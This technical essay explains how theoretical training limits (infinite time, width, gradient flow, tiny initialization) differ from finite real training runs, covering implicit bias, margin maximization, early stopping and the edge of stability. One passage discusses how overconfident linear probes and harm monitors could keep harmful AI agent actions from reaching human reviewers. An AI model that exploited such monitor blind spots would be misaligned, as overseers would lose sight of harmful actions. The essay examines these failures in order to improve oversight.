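# Training theory in the limit and training on a finite budget: what it means for AI safety methods

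## What do theoretical limits assume about training?

A training limit is an idealization in which some quantity in a neural network's training goes to infinity, such as training time, or to zero, such as the size of each update. Theorists work in these limits because the equations of training become simpler there. Actual training uses a finite number of steps, a finite amount of data, a network of finite width, and numbers of limited precision. Several AI safety methods are justified by results that hold only in a limit, but they are applied to networks trained in finite runs. How much this matters depends on how far a run is from the limit and on what happens during the run.

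### The parts of a training run

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) breaks the training of a network down into architecture, data, objective and learning rule. The architecture is the sequence of operations that turns an input into an output, usually layers of simple units called neurons. The width of a layer is the number of neurons in it. The objective is the training loss L, which measures how badly the network does on its data. For a language model, L is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next in the data.

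The learning rule starts from random weights, the initialization, whose typical size is α. It then repeats a gradient step:

θ(k+1) = θ(k) − η ∇L(θ(k))

Here θ stands for all the weights, ∇L is the gradient, which points in the direction where the loss rises fastest, and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. In practice, each step uses only a sample of the data, called a batch. One full pass through the data is called an epoch. A run has converged when further steps no longer noticeably change the loss.

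Large networks usually have more weights than the data can determine, so infinitely many settings of the weights give zero training error. *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (2020) points out that these settings differ in how well they do on new data. For example, let a model with two weights predict w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and let its only training example have inputs (1, 1) and target 2. Every pair of weights that sums to 2 fits this example exactly. The gradient of the squared error always lies along (1, 1), so gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount. If it starts from (0, 0), it ends at (1, 1), and if it starts from (2, −2), it ends at (3, −1). For the new input (1, 0), the first solution predicts 1 and the second predicts 3.

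Both solutions fit the data equally well, so which one training reaches depends on the algorithm and its starting point. Theorists call an algorithm's tendency to reach some of these solutions rather than others its implicit bias. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes the ideal result as finding a function R(θ) such that, if training converges to zero loss, it ends at the zero-loss solution with the smallest R. In the two-weight model started from zero, R is the sum of the squared weights.

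### Five limits

Theorists who assume infinite training time study only where training ends up. Nobody can write down the whole training path of a real network, but the endpoint sometimes has a simple description. In the two-weight model at η = 0.1, the error shrinks by a factor of 0.6 at every step, so about 0.6% of it remains after ten steps, and it never reaches zero in a finite number of steps. The limit ignores both when to stop training and how fast training converges, so a theorem about the endpoint applies equally to a run that gets close to it in a thousand steps and one that takes 10³⁰.

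Infinitesimal initialization, α → 0, removes the starting point's effect on the final weights. In the two-weight model, a start at (2α, −2α) leads to (1 + 2α, 1 − 2α), and the 2α offset disappears only as α shrinks to zero. Small initial weights have a larger effect in networks with several layers, where, as Simon and colleagues describe, they strengthen a tendency to learn the components of a task one after another, starting with the strongest. In simple cases, theorists can solve for the whole sequence. Real networks start from weights of ordinary size. Each layer's gradient contains the other layers' weights as a factor, so a network that starts very close to zero learns very slowly at first.

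Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps:

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ)

Under gradient flow, the weights follow a smooth curve, so calculus applies. The loss never rises, because dL/dt = −‖∇L‖², and in networks without nonlinearities certain differences between the weights of neighbouring layers stay constant throughout training. Gradient flow leaves out the learning rate and, in the usual version, which computes every gradient on the full dataset, the noise from batches. In the two-weight model, gradient flow never diverges, although ordinary gradient descent does for any learning rate η above 0.5.

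Infinite width lets theorists replace individual neurons with a distribution over neurons. *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks* (2021) explains that this makes it possible to prove that training reaches a global minimum, the lowest loss available. How the network behaves in the limit depends on how fast the final layer's weights shrink as the width grows. If they shrink like one over the square root of the width, the network's internal features barely move, and it behaves like a linear model in fixed features. This is called the kernel regime, or lazy training, and it is governed by the neural tangent kernel (NTK), a measure of similarity between inputs. If the weights shrink like one over the width, the features change substantially, which is called the rich regime. In both regimes, the network is large enough to fit every training example in any fixed dataset exactly, which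 is called interpolation.

The last limit is unlimited compute or data. If every training step uses fresh examples, the network can't memorize them. In the wide networks of the 2021 paper, the predictor then converges to the best possible one, though potentially slowly and after many observations. Safety research often relies on a broader form of this idea, the asymptotic guarantee, which is a proof that a training process meets a specification if it has enough resources. This limit leaves out how much compute and data training requires, and the guarantees usually don't quantify "enough".

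### What a current run looks like

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents a large training run in unusual detail. The biggest model has 375 billion parameters, about 23 billion of them active for each token. Its pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, took 450,000 steps with 34 million tokens per batch, for a total of 15.1 trillion tokens. The loss averaged 0.98 over the final thousand steps. If the loss is in natural logarithms, as is usual, the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 0.38, which is far from interpolation.

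The learning rate was still at its peak when pretraining ended, so the weights had not settled, and the team averaged the last four saved checkpoints to imitate the effect of smaller steps. Another 57,000 steps on more carefully chosen data brought the loss to 0.41, but this figure is not comparable with the earlier one because the text was different and the contexts were longer. The trajectory that led to the final model contains 154 sudden spikes in the loss, and the team rewound the run to an earlier checkpoint 40 times. Gradient flow has no counterpart to the high final learning rate, the checkpoint averaging, the change of data, the spikes or the rewinds.

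Most pretraining data are used roughly once. In *OPEN-1B* (2026), each source completes 0.89 epochs and no document appears twice. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a 6-trillion-token mix drawn from a pool of 9 trillion, and the models in the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) trained on more than 30 trillion tokens from a pool of about 27 trillion. Some sources are repeated more often. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, list high-quality sources that run for two to six epochs and one German source that runs for 8.4, while they leave out mediocre web text altogether. There are also exceptions to single-pass training, such as the four epochs over 570 billion tokens in *Loop the Loopies!* (2026). On the whole, pretraining is fairly close to the idealization of endless fresh data and very far from that of endless time on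 a fixed dataset.

Developers then fine-tune the model, continuing its training on a narrower task, such as following instructions or solving problems with checkable answers. This stage is short. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) gives a total of 1,480 update steps for all the model's reinforcement learning on reasoning, in which training on practice problems makes successful attempts more likely. One interpretation in the report is that such training keeps the weights relatively close to where they started. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* received about 330 billion tokens of supervised fine-tuning, roughly 2% of its pretraining total.

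### Why training stops before convergence

The main reason is economic. Compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters N times the number of tokens D, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade one against the other. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted the loss after S steps with a sum of two terms:

L = (N₀/N)^0.076 + (S₀/S)^0.76

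N₀ and S₀ are fitted constants. When the data are fresh, the loss on a new batch also estimates the loss on unseen text, so one symbol can stand for both. The first term is the loss that a network of size N would reach after unlimited steps, and the second is the further reduction available from longer training. If a developer makes the network 1% larger and the run 1% shorter, the first term falls by 0.076% and the second rises by 0.76%, so the change lowers the total loss as long as the second term is less than a tenth of the first. On this fit, the best use of a compute budget is to stop training when the loss is about 10% above its converged value. Training to convergence would waste compute that could lower the loss further if used to train a larger network.

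Later work kept the principle and changed the numbers. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reported on more than 400 training runs and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, which meant that the large models of the day had seen far too little data. The formula behind this result, known by the name of the model Chinchilla, is:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

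E is the irreducible loss, the unpredictability of the text itself. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the optimum by fixing the product of N and D, substituting for D, and setting the derivative of the loss with respect to N to zero. If a and b are equal, the optimum lies where A/N^a = B/D^a, so the ratio D/N is (B/A)^(1/a). With a = 0.35 and B = 2.85A, this is about 20 tokens per parameter. At that point, limited data and limited parameters contribute equally to the excess loss. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) finds a lower ratio, 10 to 12, on newer datasets.

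E also means that a loss well above zero is not by itself a sign of incomplete training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the original estimate of E as about 1.69. The loss of 0.98 in *K2-Horizon* is lower, presumably because much of its data is synthetic text, which is easier to predict. On fresh data, a model converges when its loss reaches the floor for that text. Interpolation goes further and requires the model to memorize its training data.

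Many developers now train well past the compute-optimal point because a smaller model is cheaper to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* puts LLaMA-3 8B's training data at roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter. Training at this ratio still stops short of convergence. In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024), the loss of a 150-million-parameter model was still falling at 10,000 tokens per parameter, although each further gain took exponentially more data.

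### How a limit can mislead

Theory can provide guarantees or recommendations. A guarantee is a claim that a property will hold, such as that a classifier will end up with the largest possible margin (the distance by which the closest training example lies on the correct side of the boundary, after scaling by a norm of the weights). A recommendation is advice about how to choose a setting. For example, infinite-width theory has produced a successful rule for rescaling the learning rate so that a value tuned on a small network also works on a large one. Engineers can try such a rule and drop it if it fails. A guarantee is harder to check because people want it mostly for situations they cannot test.

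Recommendations can still reverse as the training budget changes. *K2-Horizon* compared three data mixes at 1.5 billion parameters. The mix richest in instruction-style data scored best, but extrapolation to larger models and longer runs ranked it last. The paper relied on the extrapolation.

The simplest reason a limit can mislead is that the training run never reaches it. A theorem about networks with zero training loss does not directly apply to a language model whose training stopped at a loss of 0.98. The theorem may still be informative if the predicted behaviour begins to appear earlier, at a point that may be called the crossover. Locating the crossover requires a rate of convergence, which a description of the endpoint does not provide.

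A run can also reach the limit that the theory assumes, but only after passing the point where the model did best on new data. This happens when developers repeat a limited dataset many times. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) found that a second epoch helps nearly as much as fresh data. But for a model of 164 million parameters trained on half a billion unique tokens, the lowest predicted loss on held-out text comes after 5.3 epochs. Past that point, every way of using more compute within the range they studied makes the loss worse. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026), the best stopping point on a corpus of 100 million tokens falls from 21 epochs to 6 as the models grow. The remedy is early stopping, which ends training before the training loss reaches its minimum. In grokking, by contrast, a network performs well on new data only long after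 it has fitted its training data.

These results fit poorly with what Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis, the belief that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones and that finiteness typically reduces performance but saves resources. This is plausible for width but much less so for training time on a fixed dataset, where stopping early can both save compute and improve performance.

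Finally, taking two limits in different orders can give different results. The two-weight model, started at (2, −2), shows this when we add weight decay, which shrinks all weights by a small fraction at each step. If that fraction goes to zero first and training time then goes to infinity, the weights end at (3, −1), as before. If time goes to infinity first, even very weak decay eventually removes the difference between the weights, and they end at (1, 1). A real run has one decay rate and one length, and their product determines which result is closer. With the settings in *K2-Horizon*, weight decay alone would shrink the starting weights to about 1% of their size by the end of pretraining, so taking time to infinity first describes that run better. The order of limits also matters for training time and the scale of the initial weights, with larger consequences for implicit bias.

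Safety methods rely on limits because their users want assurance about behaviour that nobody has yet observed, and researchers can often prove things about such behaviour only in a limit. A result in a limit also does not depend on the details of one training run, so it could apply to future models as well as present ones if their training comes close enough to the limit.

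## How long must gradient descent run to reach its predicted solution?

In the two-weight model, every step removes a fixed share of the remaining error, so a few dozen steps bring the weights very close to their limit. Classifiers approach their limit far more slowly. The usual training loss for a classifier with two classes is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the classifier's output multiplied by the correct label, +1 or −1. This equals −log p, the loss that language models use, where p is the probability given to the correct label. The loss is positive for every finite output, so once a classifier gets all its training examples right, gradient descent can always lower the loss further by making the weights larger, and it never reaches a minimum.

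### Convergence to the largest margin

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2018), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out where the weights go in the simplest case, a linear classifier on separable data. Data are separable if some linear classifier gets every training example right. After t steps of gradient descent, the weights are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

The fixed vector ŵ points in the direction of the classifier with the largest margin, and for almost every dataset the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded. So the weights grow forever, but only like log t, and their direction approaches the maximum-margin direction with an error of order 1/log t. The loss falls much faster, like 1/t. The starting point affects only the remainder, as does the learning rate if it is small enough.

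A case with one weight and one example shows where the logarithm comes from. Let the input be 1, and replace the logistic loss with e^(−w), which is nearly the same when w is large. Gradient flow gives dw/dt = e^(−w), so the gradient shrinks as the weight grows. Starting from zero, the solution is w = log(1 + t), with a loss of 1/(1 + t).

With several examples, each one contributes to the gradient in proportion to e^(−m). An example with m = 20 contributes about 1/22,000 as much as one with m = 10, so as the weights grow, almost all of the gradient comes from the examples closest to the boundary, known as the support vectors. The weights then grow along a combination of support vectors, which is the defining property of the maximum-margin classifier. The other examples' earlier contributions remain in ρ(t) and matter less only because log t keeps growing.

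Gradient descent therefore needs a very large number of steps to get close to the limit. After 10⁶ steps, log t is 13.8. Halving the remaining error requires doubling log t to 27.6, which takes 10¹² steps in total, and halving it again takes 10²⁴.

Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. After 4,000 epochs, the network classified every training image correctly, and its training loss was 3 × 10⁻⁵. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, its error rate on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but its loss on the same images rose from 0.52 to 1.18. Error and loss can move in opposite directions because larger weights increase the loss on every image the network still gets wrong. Soudry and colleagues advised developers to use the error rate to decide when to stop and to ignore a rising held-out loss.

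*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extended the theory to deep networks in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. Many standard networks have this property if their bias terms are removed. Once the loss is low enough to guarantee that every training example is classified correctly, a smoothed version of the margin never decreases. The direction of the weights approaches a stationary point of the margin-maximization problem, which may not give the largest possible margin.

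### How the scale of the initial weights changes the solution

A linear classifier ends up at the same place from any starting point. In a network with several layers, the starting scale α can decide which solution a finite run finds. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, analysed this in a diagonal linear network, in which each input feature passes through its own chain of D weights. If the weights in a chain start out equal, they stay equal, and the network computes

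output = Σ wᵢxᵢ, with wᵢ = uᵢ^D − vᵢ^D

All the u's and v's start at α, so every wᵢ starts at zero however large α is. The network can represent the same functions as an ordinary linear model, but it learns them differently. The gradient for uᵢ contains the factor uᵢ^(D−1), so a weight grows faster as it gets larger.

Under the squared loss, gradient flow with a very large α converges to the solution with the smallest l2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights), as a linear model in the kernel regime would. If α is very small, it converges to the solution with the smallest l1 norm (the sum of the weights' absolute values), which tends to use few features. For a single training example with inputs (2, 1) and target 2, the l2 solution is (0.8, 0.4) and the l1 solution is (1, 0).

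The difference matters most when only a few features are relevant. If r of d features affect the target, the l1 solution needs on the order of r log d examples to do well on new data, while the l2 solution needs on the order of d. But for gradient descent to get close to the l1 solution, α has to be exponentially small at depth 2 and only polynomially small from depth 3 on.

Woodworth and colleagues saw a similar transition in ordinary networks. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, networks initialized at up to twice the standard scale made about 1.4% errors on new digits, while those initialized at 50 times the standard scale or more made about 2.4%. All of the networks fitted the training data perfectly. The standard scale was just outside the kernel regime.

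### The loss at which a classifier leaves the kernel regime

Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification*, studied the same diagonal networks as classifiers, with the exponential loss e^(−m). A classifier never reaches zero loss, so the solution depends on the loss L at which training stops as well as on α. They let α go to infinity and L go to zero together, and found that the boundary of the kernel regime lies at

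L = exp(−Θ(α^D))

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". The reason is that a classifier with loss L has outputs of about log(1/L). In a network whose weights all start at α, changing the weights by a small fraction changes the outputs by roughly that fraction of α^D. As long as log(1/L) is much smaller than α^D, training barely changes the weights relative to their starting size. The network then stays in the kernel regime and finds the maximum-margin classifier in the l2 norm. When log(1/L) becomes comparable to α^D, the weights have to change by amounts similar to their own size, and the network leaves the kernel regime.

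At the boundary, the solution depends on the ratio μ = α^D / log(1/L). Among all classifiers that give every training example an m of at least 1, gradient flow finds the one with the smallest penalty Q. At depth 2 the penalty is

Q(w) = Σ q(wᵢ/μ), with q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z arcsinh(z/2)

For small z, q(z) is close to z²/4, so a large μ gives the l2 solution. For large z, q(z) grows like |z| log |z|, which is almost proportional to |z|, so a small μ gives the l1 solution. Q changes slowly from l2-like to l1-like behavior as z grows. Splitting one weight into two equal halves reduces an l2 penalty (the sum of squares) by 50% and leaves an l1 penalty unchanged. Under Q, the reduction is 49% at z = 1, 12% at z = 1,000 and 5% at z = 1,000,000.

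The results for the boundary and for the l1 solution require a stability condition on the support vectors. From some point in the kernel regime until training stops, any example that is not a support vector of the final classifier must stay farther from the boundary than the closest examples by some fixed factor. Without this condition, the network still leaves the kernel regime at the same scale, but nobody has characterized its path after that. In one simulation, the support vectors changed when μ reached about 0.04, and the classifier stopped following the path that Q predicts. The condition can also fail in deeper networks, because at a fixed α and unlimited time their limit is tied to a penalty that favours sparse solutions more strongly than the l1 norm does.

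We can write the loss as L = exp(−α^D/μ). In a depth-2 simulation with three training examples, Moroshko and colleagues found that the classifier had just left the kernel regime's l2 solution at μ = 0.5 and was close to the l1 solution at μ = 0.001. With α = 100, leaving the kernel regime requires a loss of exp(−10,000/0.5) = exp(−20,000), or about 10⁻⁸⁷⁰⁰. With α = 1, getting close to the l1 solution requires a loss of exp(−1,000), or about 10⁻⁴³⁴. Both are smaller than the smallest positive number that standard double precision can represent, about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴.

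For a single training example with inputs (2, 1), the equations can be solved exactly at depth 2:

w₁ = 2α² sinh(8s), w₂ = 2α² sinh(4s)

Here s is the loss added up over the training time so far. The ratio w₂/w₁ starts at 0.5 (the l2 solution) and falls towards 0 (the l1 solution). The ratio depends only on μ, and is 0.49 at μ = 0.5 and 0.045 at μ = 0.001. The table gives the training loss at these two values of μ.

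| Initial scale α | Loss at ratio 0.49 (just leaving the l2 solution) | Loss at ratio 0.045 (close to the l1 solution) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 10⁻⁸⁷⁰⁰ | about 10^(−4,300,000) |
| 1 | 0.14 | about 10⁻⁴³⁴ |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.000045 |

At α = 1, the network leaves the l2 solution almost immediately but doesn't get near the l1 solution at any loss that an ordinary run reaches, so neither limit describes it well in between. Moroshko and colleagues also found in simulations that the implicit bias at reasonable settings matched neither limit.

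### Why the order of limits matters

These results explain how two theorems about classifiers that seem to contradict each other can both be true. The theorems take the limits of α and training time in different orders. One takes α to infinity first, and implies that a network with a large enough α stays in the kernel regime for any fixed training time. In this case log(1/L) stays smaller than α^D, and the result is the l2 solution. The other takes training time to infinity first, so log(1/L) eventually exceeds α^D however large α is. This implies that a network with any fixed α eventually leaves the kernel regime and reaches the rich solution.

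With the squared loss, the order makes no difference. The network only has to match finite targets, and the gradient is zero once it does. If α is large, the weights need to change by only a tiny fraction to reach those targets, so the network stays close to the kernel solution however long it trains. With the exponential loss, the outputs have to grow without bound, so any starting scale eventually becomes small by comparison. A kernel-regime theorem proved for the squared loss therefore doesn't automatically apply to a classifier trained with the logistic loss, which behaves like the exponential loss late in training.

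### Ways to reach the limit sooner

Judging by the bottom row of the table, the simplest remedy is to start with smaller weights. In the one-example network, ordinary gradient flow takes a training time of about 10⁴³⁰ to reduce the ratio to 0.045 if α = 1, but only about 300 if α = 0.1.

A smaller α makes training slower to start. The time needed to escape from near zero grows only like log(1/α) at depth 2, but like 1/α^(D−2) at greater depths D. For a feature with input 2 and α = 0.01, this time is about 1 at depth 2, 17 at depth 3 and 6 × 10¹³ at depth 10. Woodworth and colleagues therefore suggest using the largest α that still gives good results on new data.

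With α^D fixed, greater depth helps in the late phase. To bring the l1 norm of the solution within a fraction δ of its minimum, a depth-2 network needs log(1/L) to be about α² exp(1/δ). For deeper networks, the requirement grows only polynomially in 1/δ. Moroshko and colleagues ran simulations at depths 2, 3 and 10, on a dataset where the rich solution is the same at every depth, and confirmed that deeper networks approached it without needing such small losses.

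Changing the step size is a more powerful remedy. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) showed that with a fixed learning rate, 1/log t is the best possible rate for a broad family of losses. The paper then divided each gradient by its length or by the current loss, so that steps no longer shrink as the loss falls. For linear classifiers with the exponential loss, this improves the rate to log t/√t. Ignoring constants, the error after 10¹² steps falls from about 0.036 to about 0.00003.

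In gradient flow, dividing the gradient by the loss changes only how fast the weights move along their path. With this change, the one-example network reaches a ratio of 0.045 in fewer than 800 steps of size 0.001, whatever α is. The final loss may be far too small for double precision, but the program uses only its logarithm.

Adjusting the step size during training can speed up the approach to the limit, which answers the objection that the limit is unreachable in principle. Moroshko and colleagues used normalized steps in all their simulations. Lyu and Li raised the learning rate as the loss fell, and trained a convolutional network on MNIST to a loss below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰ within 9,000 epochs. After 10,000 epochs, its normalized margin was about 0.0012, compared with 0.00018 at a constant learning rate.

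Normalized steps sometimes help on new data too. In tests by Nacson and colleagues, they reduced the error on CIFAR-10 from 9.9% to 6.9% when every step used the full dataset. But the same network reached 4.45% with a standard recipe that used batches, momentum (which carries part of each step into the next) and weight decay. Developers have had little reason to switch to normalized steps, and ordinary runs stop far from the limit. Adam, the optimizer behind most large models, also rescales its steps, but it does so separately for each weight and can approach a different solution.

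### Early stopping and calibration

Even a developer who could reach the limit might not want to. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) compares gradient descent stopped at a well-chosen step with gradient descent run forever. In its setting, the inputs are Gaussian and a logistic model with true weights w* generates the labels. The labels are noisy, so even a classifier that uses w* makes mistakes. There are at least as many independent features as training examples, so the training data are separable even though the underlying population is not. Training starts with all weights at zero and uses a fixed step size.

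A classifier is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match the true probabilities. Wu and colleagues measure the calibration error as the average of (p − p*)², where p is the predicted probability of the label +1 for a given input and p* is the true probability. They prove that for every problem of this kind, with a suitable stopping time, the calibration error goes to zero as the number of training examples grows. If training continues forever, the calibration error stays above a positive constant, and the logistic risk, which is the average logistic loss on new data, grows to infinity.

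This happens because the weights grow without bound, which pushes every predicted probability to 0 or 1. If the true probability is 0.7, a prediction of 1 adds 0.09 to the average, and a prediction of 0 adds 0.49. Even a classifier with exactly the right boundary would fail this way.

Overconfidence, the worst property of the maximum-margin solution, also appears long before training reaches that solution. For a new input as far from the boundary as the support vectors, Soudry and colleagues' formula gives an output of about log t plus a constant after t steps, so the classifier's predicted chance of a mistake is roughly proportional to 1/t. After 1,000 steps, this chance is on the order of 0.1%, while the error in the direction of the weights is still on the order of 1/7.

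Soudry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network seems to have been in this position. If nearly all of its final held-out loss of 1.18 came from the 8.9% of images it misclassified, the average loss on those images was about 13, which corresponds to a probability of about two in a million for the correct class.

Dividing the outputs by a constant chosen on held-out data can reduce overconfidence after training, but it doesn't move the boundary. Wu and colleagues also prove that the boundary itself can be worse when the number of independent features exceeds the number of examples n by a factor of about log n and only a few features affect the label. In that setting, every classifier that fits all the training labels has an error rate at least on the order of 1/√(log n) above the best possible. Halving this bound requires raising n to the fourth power, for example from 1,000 to 10¹². Early stopping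 needs only polynomially many examples. If the variance of the i-th feature falls off like 1/i², halving the excess error guaranteed for early stopping takes about eight times as many examples.

*Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification* (Buna, Liu and Rebeschini, 2026) extends the result to two Gaussian clusters in which a fixed share of the labels is flipped at random, without the assumption that only a few features matter. When the variances of the features fall off fast enough, early stopping achieves the best worst-case rate that any method can, while classifiers that fit all the training labels can still need exponentially more data. In the paper's experiment, with 972 examples, 3,888 features and 10% of labels flipped, the excess error on new data first fell and then rose as training approached interpolation.

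The stopping times in these theorems depend on the true weights, which nobody knows in practice, so the theorems show that a good stopping time exists but give no rule for finding it. A developer would have to look for it with held-out data. The benefit of early stopping also depends on noise in the labels. Earlier work on noiseless data found no comparable advantage, and in some high-dimensional problems the maximum-margin classifier does well even with noise.

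The results apply more directly to small classifiers than to the pretraining of language models, which stays far from interpolation. Linear probes are a safety tool that often fits the assumptions. They are linear classifiers that researchers train on a network's internal activations to detect things like deception. The activations often have thousands of dimensions, and researchers may have only a few hundred labelled examples, so the training data are usually separable.

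Calibration matters for such tools because people act on their probabilities. Suppose a monitor estimates how likely each action of an AI agent is to be harmful, and a person reviews every action above 10%. If 30% of actions of a certain kind are harmful, a calibrated monitor sends every action of that kind to the reviewer. An overconfident monitor with the same decision boundary classifies these actions as harmless and gives them a probability of harm near zero, so the reviewer sees none. The reviewer could lower the threshold, but would need held-out data to know how far. The advice to ignore a rising held-out loss therefore suits a classifier used only for its labels, but is risky when users rely on its probabilities.

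An l2 penalty can offer protection in place of early stopping. Wu and colleagues compared gradient descent after t steps of size η with full training under an l2 penalty of strength 1/(ηt). For any smooth convex loss, the two sets of weights differ in direction by at most 45 degrees, and the ratio of their lengths is between 0.585 and 3.415. Wu and colleagues' guarantees for early stopping also hold for the penalized classifier, which a developer can safely train to convergence because the penalty keeps its weights finite.

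## Do practical optimizers follow their idealized versions?

The results on margins assume gradient flow or gradient descent with a learning rate small enough that the loss falls at every step. Developers use larger steps, compute gradients from batches and usually train with Adam instead of plain gradient descent. Each of these choices can change which solution a run finds.

### Sharpness and the edge of stability

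Under gradient flow, the loss can only fall. With finite steps, this depends on the curvature of the loss surface. Suppose the loss along one direction is λx²/2, where x is the distance from the minimum and λ is the curvature. Each step of gradient descent then gives

x(k+1) = (1 − ηλ) x(k)

If λ is below 2/η, x shrinks towards zero. If λ is above 2/η, the factor is less than −1, so x changes sign and grows in size at every step. At η = 0.01, the threshold is 200. The size of x falls by 10% per step with a curvature of 190 and grows by 10% with a curvature of 210. The two-weight model has a constant curvature of 4 in its steepest direction, so gradient descent diverges there for η above 0.5.

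Sharpness is the largest curvature of the loss in any direction at the network's current weights. Traditional analyses assume that it stays below 2/η throughout training. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) measured the sharpness of networks trained with full-batch gradient descent, which computes every gradient on the whole dataset. The sharpness rose until it reached 2/η, when the weights began to oscillate along the sharpest direction and the loss jumped. But training did not diverge, and the sharpness then hovered at or just above 2/η while the loss fluctuated over short periods and declined over long ones. They observed this in fully connected and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and in a Transformer, the architecture behind language models, on a small text dataset.

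For one standard image network, the team also computed the gradient flow path numerically and found that sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,228 along it. Gradient descent could stay stable at that peak only with a learning rate below 2/2,228, or about 0.0009, and would then need at least 16,622 steps to reach 99% training accuracy. With a learning rate of 0.16, it needed 329 steps. The stability threshold for sharpness at that rate is 12.5, so the faster run stayed in a region about 180 times flatter than the sharpest point of gradient flow.

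Gradient flow still describes the early part of many runs well. In many of the networks, gradient descent followed it closely at any learning rate until the sharpness reached 2/η, so the steps did not have to be vanishingly small. The Transformer and a deep linear network were exceptions. Once the sharpness reaches 2/η, the learning rate limits it. Cutting the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 in the middle of a run made the sharpness immediately start rising again, and it stopped near 300.

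### An equation for the average path

The sharpness stops rising because of a term that traditional analyses leave out. Suppose the weights oscillate around an average position w̄, and x is their current displacement along the sharpest direction u. The gradient is then approximately

∇L(w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + xλu + ½x²∇λ

The middle term drives the oscillation and averages to zero because x alternates in sign. The last term contains x², so it doesn't average to zero. It adds a small movement towards lower sharpness to each gradient step, and this effect gets stronger as the oscillation grows.

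The loss L = ½yx² − y, with weights x and y, shows how this leads to a balance. Its curvature in the x direction is y. Gradient flow raises y at a rate of 1 when x is zero, but when x oscillates, the average rate drops to 1 minus half the average of x². Once y passes 2/η, the oscillation grows until the average of x² exceeds 2, which makes y fall again.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, used this mechanism to derive a differential equation for the averaged path, which they call the central flow. When one direction is unstable, it is

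dw/dt = −[∇L + ½σ²∇λ]

Here σ² is the average of x². Keeping the sharpness at 2/η requires σ² = −2(∇λ·∇L)/‖∇λ‖², which equals 2 in the example with x and y. While the sharpness is below 2/η, σ² is zero and the central flow is the same as gradient flow. At the threshold, the central flow removes the part of the gradient that would increase the sharpness. The learning rate therefore affects which weights a run can reach as well as how fast it reaches them.

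The loss along the central flow never rises. The loss of the actual run is higher by σ²/η on average, because the weights bounce between the walls of a valley while their average moves along its floor. This may help explain why averaging checkpoints, as in *K2-Horizon*, can have an effect similar to taking smaller steps.

The equation tracked real runs well in tests on six architectures, all with small networks and datasets. In one run with a learning rate of 0.01, a vision Transformer reached a sharpness of 200 at around step 2,900. From then on, its weights moved further and further from gradient flow but stayed close to the central flow. The equation also predicted the size of the oscillations and the smoothed loss curve. It was less accurate at high learning rates, and less accurate for the −log p loss of language models than for squared error. The derivation is a heuristic argument rather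 than a proof, so the evidence for the equation comes from these experiments.

All of this concerns full-batch training. In their 2021 experiments, Cohen and colleagues found that with smaller batches the sharpness did not always settle at a fixed value. Higher learning rates and smaller batches both kept the sharpness lower, but no simple formula gave its level.

This problem may affect the margin results less than other uses of gradient flow. When a classifier's outputs become large, the logistic loss flattens and the sharpness usually falls, so gradient flow may again approximate training well in the late phase. The run still enters that phase from a different point than gradient flow would, which doesn't affect the final direction of a linear classifier but can matter for a deep network.

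### Gradient noise in single-pass training

A gradient computed from a batch differs from the gradient over all the data by some noise. In older practice, where developers repeated a fixed dataset many times, this noise seemed useful because small batches often led to networks that did better on new data. Theories without noise therefore seemed to leave out something important.

In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) tested whether small batches still lead to lower loss on new data when each training example appears only once. They trained GPT-2-small, a 124-million-parameter language model, on web text, along with two image networks. With repeated data, large batches were ahead at first, but small batches eventually reached a lower loss on new data. With fresh data, large batches were better at every step. Small batches can still save compute because each step uses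 less of it.

The noisy runs could have been heading for a different, worse solution or following the same path less accurately. To find out which, the team trained GPT-2-small with batches of 64 sequences for 2,880 steps and then switched to batches of 512. The loss dropped sharply and then followed the curve of a run that had used large batches from the start, apart from a shift in time.

The team then compared the models' predictions directly, using half the sum of |p − q| over all possible next tokens, where p and q are the two models' probabilities. After the switch, the model differed from a large-batch model with the same loss about as much as two large-batch models with different random starting weights differ. So the noise had almost no lasting effect on the function the model learned. The weights can still differ, since many settings compute the same function.

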